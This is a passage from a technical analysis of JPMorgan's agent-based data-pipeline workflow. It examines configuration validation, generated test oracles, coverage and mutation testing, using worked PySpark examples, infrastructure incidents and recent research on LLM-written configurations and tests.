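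A large time saving is still plausible. Developers who start with a working script, a configuration file and a set of tests can skip a lot of routine work, and in practice they can answer the planner's questions. But if the three weeks included waiting for reviewers and the single day covers only the time until the pull request, the two figures measure different things. Faster drafting also gives reviewers more code to check, unless the bank has fewer features to build than its agents can write.

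### The age of the model

The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists as retired on 19 February 2026, five weeks after the paper appeared. Requests to the model fail after that date on the platforms Anthropic runs. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.1, which keeps a model's answers similar from one run to the next, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its interface in October 2026. Even before these changes, an outside team could not have repeated the test exactly, because the tasks and code are private.

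The success rate applies to a particular model with particular prompts, so a bank that keeps the workflow but changes the model has to measure the rate again. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date. A set of ten tasks with reference scripts works well for this testing, especially if the bank also compares the outputs.

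A newer model would probably raise all three success rates. When Zanoli and colleagues changed only the model in an agent tested on ELT-Bench, the agent loaded the data for nearly all the pipelines, but most of its target tables were still wrong. After a similar change at JPMorgan, almost every run could pass the gates while many of the resulting tables were still wrong.

It is less clear whether the planner would keep its lead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because coordination used effort that a capable agent could have spent on the work. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse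 than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

Building a feature is also largely sequential, so JPMorgan might do better with one strong agent. But the 0.600 from its fixed-order workflow cannot be compared with the 45% threshold, because that workflow is itself a team of agents. Kim and colleagues also found that errors spread much less in teams with a central coordinator than in teams whose agents worked independently. JPMorgan's planner has a role close to that of the coordinator.

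Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% rule in a new setting and found no sign that a team's benefit shrinks as the single agent improves, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a steep decline. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a team of agents that analyse public data. Specialised agents helped both weak and strong models, but the strongest model tested, GPT OSS 120B, is well behind today's leading models.

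Tests on business software give some reason to think that fixed structure matters less as models improve. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks, such as updating records, on three platforms. With leading models, agents that had a file system and could write their own commands in a terminal completed 73% to 79% of the tasks. Agents limited to a fixed catalogue of operations completed 33% to 39%, partly because the catalogue lacked operations that the tasks required. With a much smaller model, the completion rate fell by 31 percentage points for agents with a terminal and by 14 for those with the catalogue.

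The comparison is limited because JPMorgan's map restricts the order of the work, while the catalogue restricted which operations were available. Bechard and colleagues also accept that fixed tools make it easier to control permissions and audit what an agent did. A bank might keep the map for similar reasons, even if a single agent passed just as many runs.

The bank's current agents may already work differently. Quartz (2026) reported that Waldron, a JPMorgan executive, described AI systems moving from doing tasks alone towards delegating them, as a team manager does. Waldron expects agents to work coherently for hours, then days, then weeks. Up to five retries and a handful of planner steps would be a small part of such a run, and the published success rates are a poor guide to how often a run that long would end with correct data.

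## Configuration checks and what they prove

The first gate in the JPMorgan workflow checks the configuration file. Thakur and colleagues define a pass as the file passing validation and fitting the team's Pydantic class. Pydantic is a Python library for checking data, and a Pydantic class lists the fields a file needs and the type of each. A file can fit the class and still make the job read the wrong column, so what a pass proves depends on what the check covers.

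### Five levels of validity

JPMorgan's own class is private, but a configuration file for the daily spending job could look like this:

```yaml
source_table: purchases
key_column: customer_id
amount_column: amount_usd
output_currency: USD
days: 1
```

A matching Pydantic class is hardly longer:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel

class SpendConfig(BaseModel):
    source_table: str
    key_column: str
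    amount_column: str
    output_currency: str
    days: int = 1
```

Here `str` means text and `int` means a whole number. The file may omit `days`, in which case the job covers one day.

Such a file can be valid at five levels, and each level also requires everything above it in the table:

| Level | Requirement | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file parses | A quotation mark is never closed |
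| 2 | It has the required fields and types | `days: one` |
| 3 | The tables and columns it names exist | `amount_column: amount_us` |
| 4 | They are the right tables and columns | `amount_column: amount_local` |
| 5 | The job behaves correctly with them | The job writes 200 for a customer who spent 100 |

The software that reads YAML catches the unclosed quotation mark, and the Pydantic class catches `one`. The class accepts `amount_us` because it allows any text as a column name. To catch that typo, a program has to look the name up in the data catalogue (the bank's directory of its tables and columns) or in the database itself. Choosing the right column requires knowing what the request meant, and judging the job's behaviour requires running it on data with a known answer.

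Even the check on fields and types can miss errors, because by default Pydantic ignores fields it doesn't recognise. If an agent configuring a weekly total writes `day: 7` instead of `days: 7`, the class discards the line and uses the default of 1, so the job adds up only one day. Setting `extra="forbid"` makes the class reject unknown fields. Two teams' reports that their files pass Pydantic can therefore mean different things, depending on whether each team used this setting.

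The word "validated" can be just as vague. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents exchange typed files, including a validation report on each piece of generated code. The sample report has the status "validated" and shows that the code passed the syntax, imports and schema checks, but its entry for the runtime check is `false`.

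A successful run doesn't make the lower checks unnecessary. The job with the misspelled `day`, for example, still runs. There is also some evidence from electronics in Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*. GPT-4o mini designed 150 circuits, and each went through a structural check and a simulation. The structural check rejected 16 circuits that ran in the simulator without error, while seven that passed the structural check failed in the simulator. Another ten failed both. In a small demonstration, a resistor with one loose end gave a reading of 5.00 volts instead of 2.50, and the simulator reported no error. A stronger model made almost none of the structural mistakes, so the proportions don't carry over to other models or to pipelines. But a bank that drops its lower checks because the job runs could miss the same sort of fault.

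### A column that exists and is wrong

Suppose the purchases table has two amount columns. `amount_local` holds the price in the shop's currency, and `amount_usd` holds it in dollars. Customer A buys something in Tokyo for 6,000 yen, which the bank records as 40 dollars, and then spends 60 dollars at home.

| Purchase | `amount_local` | `amount_usd` |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6,000 | 40 |
| Home | 60 | 60 |
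| Total | 6,060 | 100 |

The request is for a total in dollars, but the agent writes `amount_local` in the configuration file. The file parses, the field contains text, and the column exists. A stricter check that the column is numeric would also pass. The job then adds yen to dollars and writes 6,060 as the total.

That number might attract attention. If A had spent 30 pounds in London, worth the same 40 dollars, the job would write 90, and nobody would notice the error. For customers who spend only dollars, the two columns are identical and the totals are correct. A test whose invented purchases are all in dollars therefore also passes, even though it runs the job and compares the result with the right answer.

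The mistake may also start in the request, which names the source columns in JPMorgan's workflow. The prompt instructs the agent to use what the request specifies, so if someone entered `amount_local` there, the agent copies it.

### Rules that would catch it

The most direct remedy is to record units in the data catalogue. JPMorgan's published template for describing datasets gives each column a name and a description, but has no field for a unit. An agent may well understand a description such as "price in the shop's currency", but an ordinary program can't reliably compare that sentence with a request for dollars. If the catalogue has a separate unit for each column, the comparison takes a few lines:

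```python
from pydantic import model_validator

UNITS = {"amount_usd": "USD", "amount_local": "mixed"}

class CheckedSpendConfig(SpendConfig):
    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def check_currency(self):
        if UNITS.get(self.amount_column) != self.output_currency:
            raise ValueError("amount column is not in output currency")
        return self
```

This is a cross-field rule, which tests whether two parts of a file are consistent. It rejects `amount_local` because "mixed" is not "USD". The rule works only if the catalogue is right, and `output_currency` should come from the person who made the request. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood the task could fill in both fields with wrong but consistent values and pass the check.

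Limits on values are weaker. A rule that flags any customer with daily spending above 5,000 would catch the 6,060 but not the 90, and it would also stop the job when a customer buys a car by card.

Data contracts are more useful. A data contract is a written agreement between the team that produces a table and the teams that use it, on what the table contains. It is usually a file that software can check, listing columns, types and allowed values, and it can include units. A contract for the purchases table would give the cross-field rule a dependable source of units and oblige the producers to warn everyone before they change what `amount_usd` means. It would not by itself catch the error, because `amount_local` holds exactly what the contract specifies. A second contract, for the output table, could require the grand total to be close to the dollar total in the card system. That check would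 expose the mixed currencies if enough customers shop abroad.

The crudest rule is an approved list of sources. In Pydantic, the line `amount_column: Literal["amount_usd"]` makes every other column invalid, so a check of fields and types catches the wrong column. Somebody has to choose the column once and keep the list up to date, and a team with a good reason to use local prices needs an exception. This is probably the easiest protection for a few heavily used measures, such as card spending, but rules based on units scale better to thousands of columns.

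None of these rules on the configuration would help with the customer table that lists A twice, because there the configuration is correct.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two large failures show how a configuration can crash the program that reads it after passing or bypassing its checks. Neither failure involved agent-written code.

CrowdStrike makes security software that checks customers' computers for signs of an attack. It distributes new detection patterns in files that it classes as configuration data, not code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the written definition of one type of pattern, which had 21 input fields, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. The company's validator compared new files with the definition,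 so its checks were also based on 21 values.

The mismatch had been there since February. It did no harm at first because the tests and the early files had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. The July file had a specific pattern in that field, so the program looked up a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed.

A bank's check on whether columns exist can fail in the same way. If the catalogue lists `amount_usd` but the live table lacks it, a check against the catalogue passes and the job crashes. Checking against the live table is safer. The test with only domestic purchases also resembles CrowdStrike's wildcard, because it never exercises the difference between the two amount columns. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing with a real pattern in every field, comparing the two field counts when it builds the program,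 and trying every new file in the component that will read it.

Configuration checks also commonly report errors that don't exist. *A Typed Lambda Calculus for LLM Agent Composition* (2026) describes a program that checked 835 agent configuration files for errors without running any code. The researchers sampled 50 of the reported errors and found that 23 were false alarms, because Python code or a setting on the computer supplied the field that seemed to be missing. As with CrowdStrike's file, which looked complete although the code lacked a value, nobody could tell from these files alone whether they would work.

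Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query ran every five minutes to produce a file of features for a model that detects bots. The query requested the columns of a particular table but did not specify which database to look in. This caused no problems while the query had access to only one database. Then engineers changed the permissions, which gave it access to a second, and it returned duplicate entries. These increased the file from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200.

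Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that handles visitors' requests, and the bad file caused errors in both. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but silently gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots risked turning away real visitors.

The duplicates resemble the customer table that lists A twice. Each entry would pass a check of its fields and types, and each refers to a column that exists. A whole-file check that no feature appears twice would have caught the fault. The limit of 200 also applied to the whole file, but the software enforced it only on the live machines, where exceeding it caused a crash.

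A review of the query that morning would have found nothing new, because nobody had changed it. During the permissions rollout, good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the database ran the query. A bank whose programs generate configuration files therefore needs to check every file as well as the code that produces it. Cloudflare plans to treat the files it generates as strictly as user input.

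### Configurations written by language models

Most published tests of how well models write configurations concern cloud infrastructure. Terraform, for example, sets up servers and storage from a text description. Its `validate` command checks that the description is consistent, and its `plan` command works out what Terraform would create or change.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 435 of the 510 descriptions GPT-5.4 wrote passed `validate`, and 318 (62% of the 510) also passed `plan`. The drop overstates the problem. Across all the models tested, 346 of the 413 failures at `plan` occurred because the description left a value for the user to supply and the test supplied none. An engineer would fix many of these in a minute. The share of valid descriptions that pass `plan` can also make a weak model look good. CodeLlama 13B had the highest share, 124 of 132, but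 it produced only those 132 valid descriptions in 510 attempts.

Neither command tests whether the result is what the user wanted. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, tested this on 458 Terraform tasks by comparing each generated configuration with a formal statement of the user's intent. Without help, the model succeeded on 27.1% of the tasks. With structured documentation, up to 75.3% of its configurations were technically valid and up to 62.6% also matched the intent. If both figures come from the same set-up, about one in six valid configurations did not match the intent. Further improvements to the documentation did little to increase the share that matched. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier system, whose output deployed successfully far more often than it did what the user had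 asked.

Results for build configurations, the files that tell a service how to compile and test software, support the same conclusion. *Doc2CI* (2026) tested 16 models and found that 79.3% of the files from the large ones conformed to the service's schema. At most 3.1% of any model's files were identical to the reference, but the others weren't necessarily wrong, since different files can do the same job. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (2025) examined 90 files by GPT-4o and found that invalid syntax was seldom the problem. More often, the model had misread the description or skipped something it plainly required. Newer models should make fewer errors of both kinds, but an automatic check is only sure to catch the syntax errors.

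A bank might also ask a model to review configurations. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros et al., 2026) tested nine models on diagnosing and repairing 231 faulty computer networks. Finding every fault was harder when there were several, and some repairs broke things that had worked. The top models almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though they then had to find those files themselves. This suggests that a model reviewing the spending job's configuration should also see the request, the catalogue and the code.

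Evidence on data contracts is thin. Bhoite (2025), in *AI-Driven Generation of Data Contracts in Modern Data Engineering Systems*, trained an old open model, LLaMA-2, to write contracts from column names and sample rows. On 500 tables, 99% of the contracts had valid syntax and, on average, 92% of the fields had the right type. Three engineers rated the contracts 4.7 out of 5 and said they mostly needed to add descriptions or constraints. Those additions would distinguish `amount_local` from `amount_usd`, so the high rating is weak evidence that the generated contracts would prevent someone from confusing the two. The paper also gives too little detail to rely heavily on its numbers.

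### Whether strict schemas hide errors

A strict schema might only move errors into values that are valid but wrong. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) describes a tool that repairs configurations for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers. If a required field is missing, the tool inserts a default value, and the file then passes the schema check whether or not the default suits the program. The study counts a repair as successful if the file fits the schema and sets off no more warnings, so it could count a wrong default as a success.

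The best evidence for the objection comes from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, who tested small models with constrained decoding. This technique blocks any piece of text that would break the schema while the model is still writing. On a set of short puzzles, the results shifted like this:

| Output | Schema only in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
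| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

Valid but wrong answers rose by 39 points, while usable answers fell by only one point. Nearly all of the rise came from previously unusable output that now looked fine. This is still worse for a bank, because these errors are now silent.

In another of Ray's tests, enforcing the schema created new errors. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema, although all of the output was valid with or without enforcement. Almost every failure was a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. When the model wrote freely and a program then put the answer into the required format, accuracy stayed at 91.5%.

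Other small models also benefited from enforcement. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured how many values were correct in output from five models. With one enforcement tool, a one-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.771 to 0.986. Two of the other models had written receipt prices as text, and with enforcement they wrote correct numbers. Enforcement did not fix a model's failure to understand the task. One model, asked to run a search and send an email, left out the email with or without the schema. The study used only 14 tasks, so the exact scores mean little.

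For larger models, enforcement seems to matter less. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a fixed format. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. Scoring was strict, with "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched off reasoning where they could. When they compared three models with and without enforcement on meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

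The more faults a schema check removes, the larger the share of wrong values among the errors that remain. That is generally not a good reason to loosen the schema. JPMorgan's gate, as published, checks a finished file, and rejecting a file cannot corrupt its values. The risk comes when an agent learns that `output_currency` is missing and retries with "USD" without knowing whether that is right.

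A schema can let a model report failure instead of guessing. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to turn pizza orders into structured data, with a way to refuse in every format. With a model of 0.8 billion parameters, 14.9% of orders were valid but wrong in JSON, a common data format, compared with 4.5% when the output used plain words. The plain-word version was also right more often, and more of its mistakes were unreadable and therefore visible. The model refused at least 95.9% of inputs that were not proper orders, but also 2% to 5% of real ones. For the spending job, the equivalent would be to allow `output_currency: unknown` and have that value stop the run and send a question to the developer.

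## Generated tests and how they know the right answer

A job with a valid configuration file can still write the wrong numbers. A test can check the numbers only against a known answer, such as a total of 100 for purchases of 40 and 60. The source of the known answer is called the test oracle. It can be a person with a calculator, a written rule, another program, or the judgement of the model that writes the test.

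Software engineers call the difficulty of finding good oracles the oracle problem. A language model can easily generate input tables, but determining what a program should return for them requires knowledge of the program's purpose. Crashes are an exception because a crash is almost always wrong, regardless of the specification. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, identifies the correctness of oracles as a central challenge, because the expected values in generated tests can match the output of faulty code.

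### One fault, four tests

Suppose the four lines of the spending job sit in a function called `daily_spend`. A test for it could look like this:

```python
def test_daily_spend(spark):
    purchases = spark.createDataFrame(
        [("A", 40), ("A", 60)], ["customer_id", "amount"])
    customers = spark.createDataFrame(
        [("A", "old")], ["customer_id", "address"])
    row = daily_spend(purchases, customers).first()
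    assert row.card_spend == 100
```

The last line makes the test fail unless the total is 100. The expected total is correct, but the test still passes on the faulty job because the invented customer table lists A only once.

Now suppose the invented table lists A twice, once for each address. The job returns 200. An agent that works from the request, "total card spending of each current customer", expects 100, so its test correctly fails. An agent that works from the code can follow the join and the sum to 200 and write that number into the test. The test then passes until somebody repairs the join. After that it fails, and the developer has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong.

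A test derived from the code records what the code does, while a test derived from the specification records what it should do. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, name four kinds of test according to how they behave on faulty and correct code. The spending job can produce all of them:

| Rows for A in the test | Expected total | On the faulty job | On a correct job | Kind of test |
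|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| 2 | 100 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| 2 | 200 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| 1 | 200 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

To measure how common each kind is, the researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, including pandas, a library for working with tables. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass.

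Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history studied, which covered up to 14 months.

The model had no description of what each change was for, so it had little basis for judging the code wrong. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested five models that did have a description. For three sets of Python exercises, the researchers collected programs that ran normally but gave some wrong answers. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Both percentages are low partly because the researchers picked faults that were hard to find.

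### JPMorgan's test prompts

Thakur and colleagues published the prompts for both of their test-writing agents, which show where the expected answers come from. On the shortest route through the workflow, the test case generator describes the tests when only an outline of the script exists, and the code generator has these descriptions when it writes the script. The test case coder then receives the finished script, the configuration file and the task description, and writes the working tests.

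This order offers some protection because the ideas for the tests come before the code, but the expected values may come after it. The format for describing a test has fields for its name, a description in words and the mocks, but none for the expected output. Unless the generator includes the value in the description, as in "should return 100", the coder chooses it after reading the script. The coder has instructions to take the logic from the task description and also to pay close attention to every detail of the script. For a customer with two addresses, the task description leads to an expected value of 100, but the script leads to 200.

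Showing the program to the tester is common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) looked at 26 articles on generated oracles and found that 75% put the program under test in the prompt. The agent then learns which functions to call and where the script reads real tables, so its tests are more likely to run, but they may also copy the script's mistakes.

The limit of ten tests keeps the suite quick to run and short enough for a reviewer to read. But the same prompt also requires a test for every method, as well as tests for edge cases. If a script has seven methods, only three tests remain for nulls, refunds, former customers and duplicate rows, unless one test covers several of these.

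When some tests fail, the coder keeps the code of those that passed and rewrites the code of the others. This saves effort and stops the coder from breaking tests that work. Rewriting the failing tests is also usually the right response, because when a test fails, the test is wrong more often than the program. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, only 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed after the last attempt had detected the planted fault, and the rest also failed on the correct code.

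However, a rule that rewrites every failing test discards those few tests, which are the ones a bank needs most. Keeping a test because it passes is also risky, since between 11% and 29% of the tests that passed on the faulty code would have failed on the correct version. These shares apply to code that contains a fault, and a bank doesn't know in advance whether its script does.

The prompt partly allows for this. It includes a warning that a test may be right and the code wrong, and an instruction for the coder to tell the planner when that happens. This may be the most valuable instruction in the test prompts, because it lets a correct test lead to a corrected script. But it works only if the agent detects a conflict. If the agent expected 200 from the start, the test passes and there is nothing to report. If it expected 100, it has to choose between its own reading of the request and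 a script that has already run without errors. The paper doesn't report how often the coder attributed a failure to the code, and the workflow can in any case finish with some tests still failing.

The instruction would be more useful if the test description had a field for the expected output, which the generator filled in before the script existed, and if any later change to that field required a person's approval. The coder could still repair mocks and imports freely, but it couldn't change the expected output from 100 to 200 without someone noticing.

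### What coverage counts

JPMorgan's prompt also asks for tests with a total coverage above 90%. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests:

line coverage = lines run ÷ executable lines × 100%.

If a script has 20 such lines and the tests run 19 of them, coverage is 95%. If the remaining line handles refunds, the team has learned that no test includes a refund. Coverage is good for finding code that the tests don't run. A related measure, branch coverage, counts how many outcomes of the program's yes-or-no decisions the tests have exercised.

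Neither measure depends on the answers the code returns. The test above would cover just as much of `daily_spend` without its `assert` line. PySpark makes this worse, because Spark delays its work until a later step needs the result. The four lines of the spending job only build a plan, so a test that calls the function and ignores the output gets full coverage even though Spark hasn't added up any purchases. Coverage also doesn't depend on which rows pass through the join, so the test with one address and the test with two get the same score.

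Current models reach high coverage (the share of code that tests run) so easily that coverage no longer distinguishes good tests from poor ones. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,000 test suites generated for 100 Python classes (units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it). The suites came from four prompts, each used with ten model configurations, such as GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning. In all 40 combinations, the median suite that ran covered 100% of the lines. Coverage was almost unrelated to the share of planted faults a suite caught (correlation 0.11).

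Coverage can be more informative when the code is known to be correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. Some coverage measures helped show which models wrote tests that would catch the bug when the models worked from the repaired methods, but coverage was unreliable when they worked from the buggy ones. A bank that has just generated a new script is closer to the second case, since it doesn't yet know whether the script is correct.

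### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether tests detect mistakes. A tool makes faulty copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If a test fails, the suite has detected that mutant.

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants made × 100%.

Here are five mutants of the spending job and what the test with one address makes of them:

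| Planted fault | Total for A | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest purchase instead of the sum | 60 | Yes |
| Take the average instead of the sum | 50 | Yes |
| Count purchases of the same amount only once | 100 | No |
| Keep the purchases of former customers | 100 | No |
| Compute one total for all customers together | 100 | No |

The test runs every line, so coverage is 100%, but it catches two of the five mutants, a mutation score of 40%. The three it misses show what the test lacks. It catches all five if the invented purchases include two of the same amount, a second customer and a former customer, and if it checks every total.

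The improved test still passes on the job that doubles spending, as long as each customer has one address. The job lacks a step to remove duplicate customer rows, and mutation testing can only alter steps that exist. Standard mutation tools would also struggle with this code because they mostly change arithmetic, comparisons and constants, while its logic is in a join and a grouping. A team might therefore have to write its own mutants.

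A wrong test can even get a high score. Suppose the test lists A twice and expects 200. It catches three of the five mutants, because counting equal amounts only once now gives 100 instead of 200. Its score of 60% is higher than the correct test's first score. Zhao and colleagues therefore did no mutation analysis on buggy code. Mutation testing has to start from tests that pass, which excludes the tests that expose a bug already in the program.

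With that limit in mind, generated tests do well. In the study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, the suites generated with the researchers' own prompt caught on average between 90.2% and 96.2% of the mutants, depending on the model, while the benchmark's human-written suites caught 88.3%. But each average covers only the classes on which that group's suites ran, so the figures don't show that models write better tests than people. Human suites ran on 82 of the 100 classes, whereas only 2,099 of the 4,000 generated suites ran to completion. Most of the Claude models' failures occurred because the prompt gave the class name with the wrong capital letters and the models copied it.

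The same results make JPMorgan's limit of ten tests look less harmful. GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrote about 14 tests per class and caught 90% of the mutants, while Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking wrote 56 and caught 94%. Overall, suites with more tests tended to score slightly lower, perhaps because the models wrote more tests for harder classes. Ten well-chosen tests could protect a short script reasonably well, as long as one of them includes a customer with two addresses.

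### Meta's tests for a single change

Meta uses planted faults to write tests as well as to grade them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that creates these faults, called mutants, and then writes tests to catch them. About half of the tests that catch mutants add no coverage, so a team that keeps only tests that raise coverage would discard them.

Those tests guard against future mistakes and must pass on today's code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for mistakes in a change an engineer has just submitted, so its tests are useful when they fail. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer meant to do, and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the model creates a mutant of the old version that contains the mistake, then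 writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. The system then runs the test on the engineer's actual change. If the test fails, the new code may contain the predicted mistake.

In a study of 22,126 generated tests, this method found a suspicious difference in 7.9% of the changes. Ordinary tests, which a model wrote for the old version without knowing about the change, found one in at most 3.6%. Most differences are intended, so Meta filters them with fixed rules and language-model judges, which cut human reviewers' work by about 70%. The team asked 41 engineers whether a difference was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other engineers each dismissed the alarm within a few minutes.

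The method doesn't assume the new code is correct, because the old version supplies the expected result and an engineer decides which version is right. It can't help with a brand-new feature, which has no old version. It would suit a later change to the spending job, such as adding refunds through another join. A model could list duplicated purchases among the risks of that change and write a test for them. Comparison runs, where both versions process the same data, also use the old code to supply the expected results.

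### Right answers from outside the code

The simplest independent oracle is a case worked out by hand. For example, someone who knows the request invents a customer with two addresses, two purchases and a refund, and writes down the expected total before seeing any code. This takes minutes and settles what the team wants, but it covers only the cases that person thinks of.

Writing down the rules makes it easier to think of more. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends a short numbered specification and one check for each rule. For the spending job, it might read:

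1. Each current customer with at least one purchase appears once.
2. Former customers do not appear.
3. Each purchase counts once, however many addresses the customer has.
4. Refunds do not reduce the total.

In the paper's experiments, this approach found more faults and raised fewer false alarms. Improving one usually worsens the other, but here missed faults and false alarms both came from missing information. Without a rule for an awkward case, a model either leaves the case out of its tests or guesses the expected answer. The fourth rule also requires the marketing and credit teams to say which total they want.

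A model can write the expected results from such rules without seeing the program. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this with five models on ten real bugs in a Java library. The expected results they wrote agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour, which is what a tester wants, although ten bugs are a small sample. But specifications also have faults. When a generated test wrongly rejects a reference program, *TestSuiteBench* (2026) checks whether the test is wrong or whether the specification contradicts the program or does not settle the point.

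It is also possible to check an output without knowing any of the individual answers, by using properties that must always hold. JPMorgan's requirement of one row per primary key is a property of this kind, but the faulty job also meets it. A more useful property is that the job neither creates nor loses money. The totals in the output must add up to the purchases made by current customers:

```python
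current = purchases.join(customers, "customer_id", "left_semi")
spent = current.agg(F.sum("amount")).first()[0]
written = output.agg(F.sum("card_spend")).first()[0]
assert spent == written
```

The option `left_semi` keeps a purchase if its customer appears in the table, and never duplicates it. For customer A, `spent` is 100 and `written` is 200, so the check fails. With an ordinary join in the first line, both figures would be 200 and the check would pass, so an agent that repeats the job's mistake in the check won't catch it. Amounts with decimals need an exact number type or a small tolerance, because Spark may add them in a different order each time. The check would also miss an error that moves spending from one customer to another, since the grand total stays the same. Its main advantage is that it works on real data, where nobody knows the correct results in advance.

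Property-based testing runs such checks on many random inputs. A tool such as Hypothesis, a Python library, generates tables and looks for one that breaks the property. If the tool can use only five customer numbers and the customer table has six rows, at least one number must appear twice, and the faulty job fails the check if that customer has made a purchase. But somebody has to specify what a valid table looks like. An agent that assumes customer numbers are unique will probably set the tool to generate only unique ones, and then even thousands of random tables won't reveal the fault.

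Another approach is to run the job twice on related inputs and check how the output changes. Testers call this metamorphic testing. *AgentAssay* (2026) presents it as an answer to the oracle problem, because a tester needs to know only the relation between the two outputs. Suppose A has two addresses and the faulty job starts from a total of 200:

| Change to the input | Correct effect on A's total | Effect in the faulty job | Is the fault visible? |
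|---|---|---|---|
| Double every amount | It doubles | 200 becomes 400 | No |
| Add a purchase of 10 | It rises by 10 | 200 becomes 220 | Yes |
| Add a third address | It stays the same | 200 becomes 300 | Yes |

The last relation also exposes the fault if A starts with only one address, because adding another turns 100 into 200. But a tester would choose it only if they suspected that addresses might affect spending. A model that reads the columns of the customer table may well suggest it if prompted to list changes that should make no difference.

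### When one model writes both code and tests

Tests are most useful when the tester's mistakes are independent of the coder's. Suppose each misreads one request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same request one time in 100. If the tester always misreads the same requests in the same way as the coder, both misread one request in ten, and the wrong code passes the tests every time.

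Even people who work separately don't make independent mistakes. N-version programming runs several versions of a program side by side and takes the majority answer, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification. On a million random inputs, several programs failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures.

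In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases, and 27 of these then made no mistakes on a million inputs. The others often failed on the same inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs were wrong, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three programming languages. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

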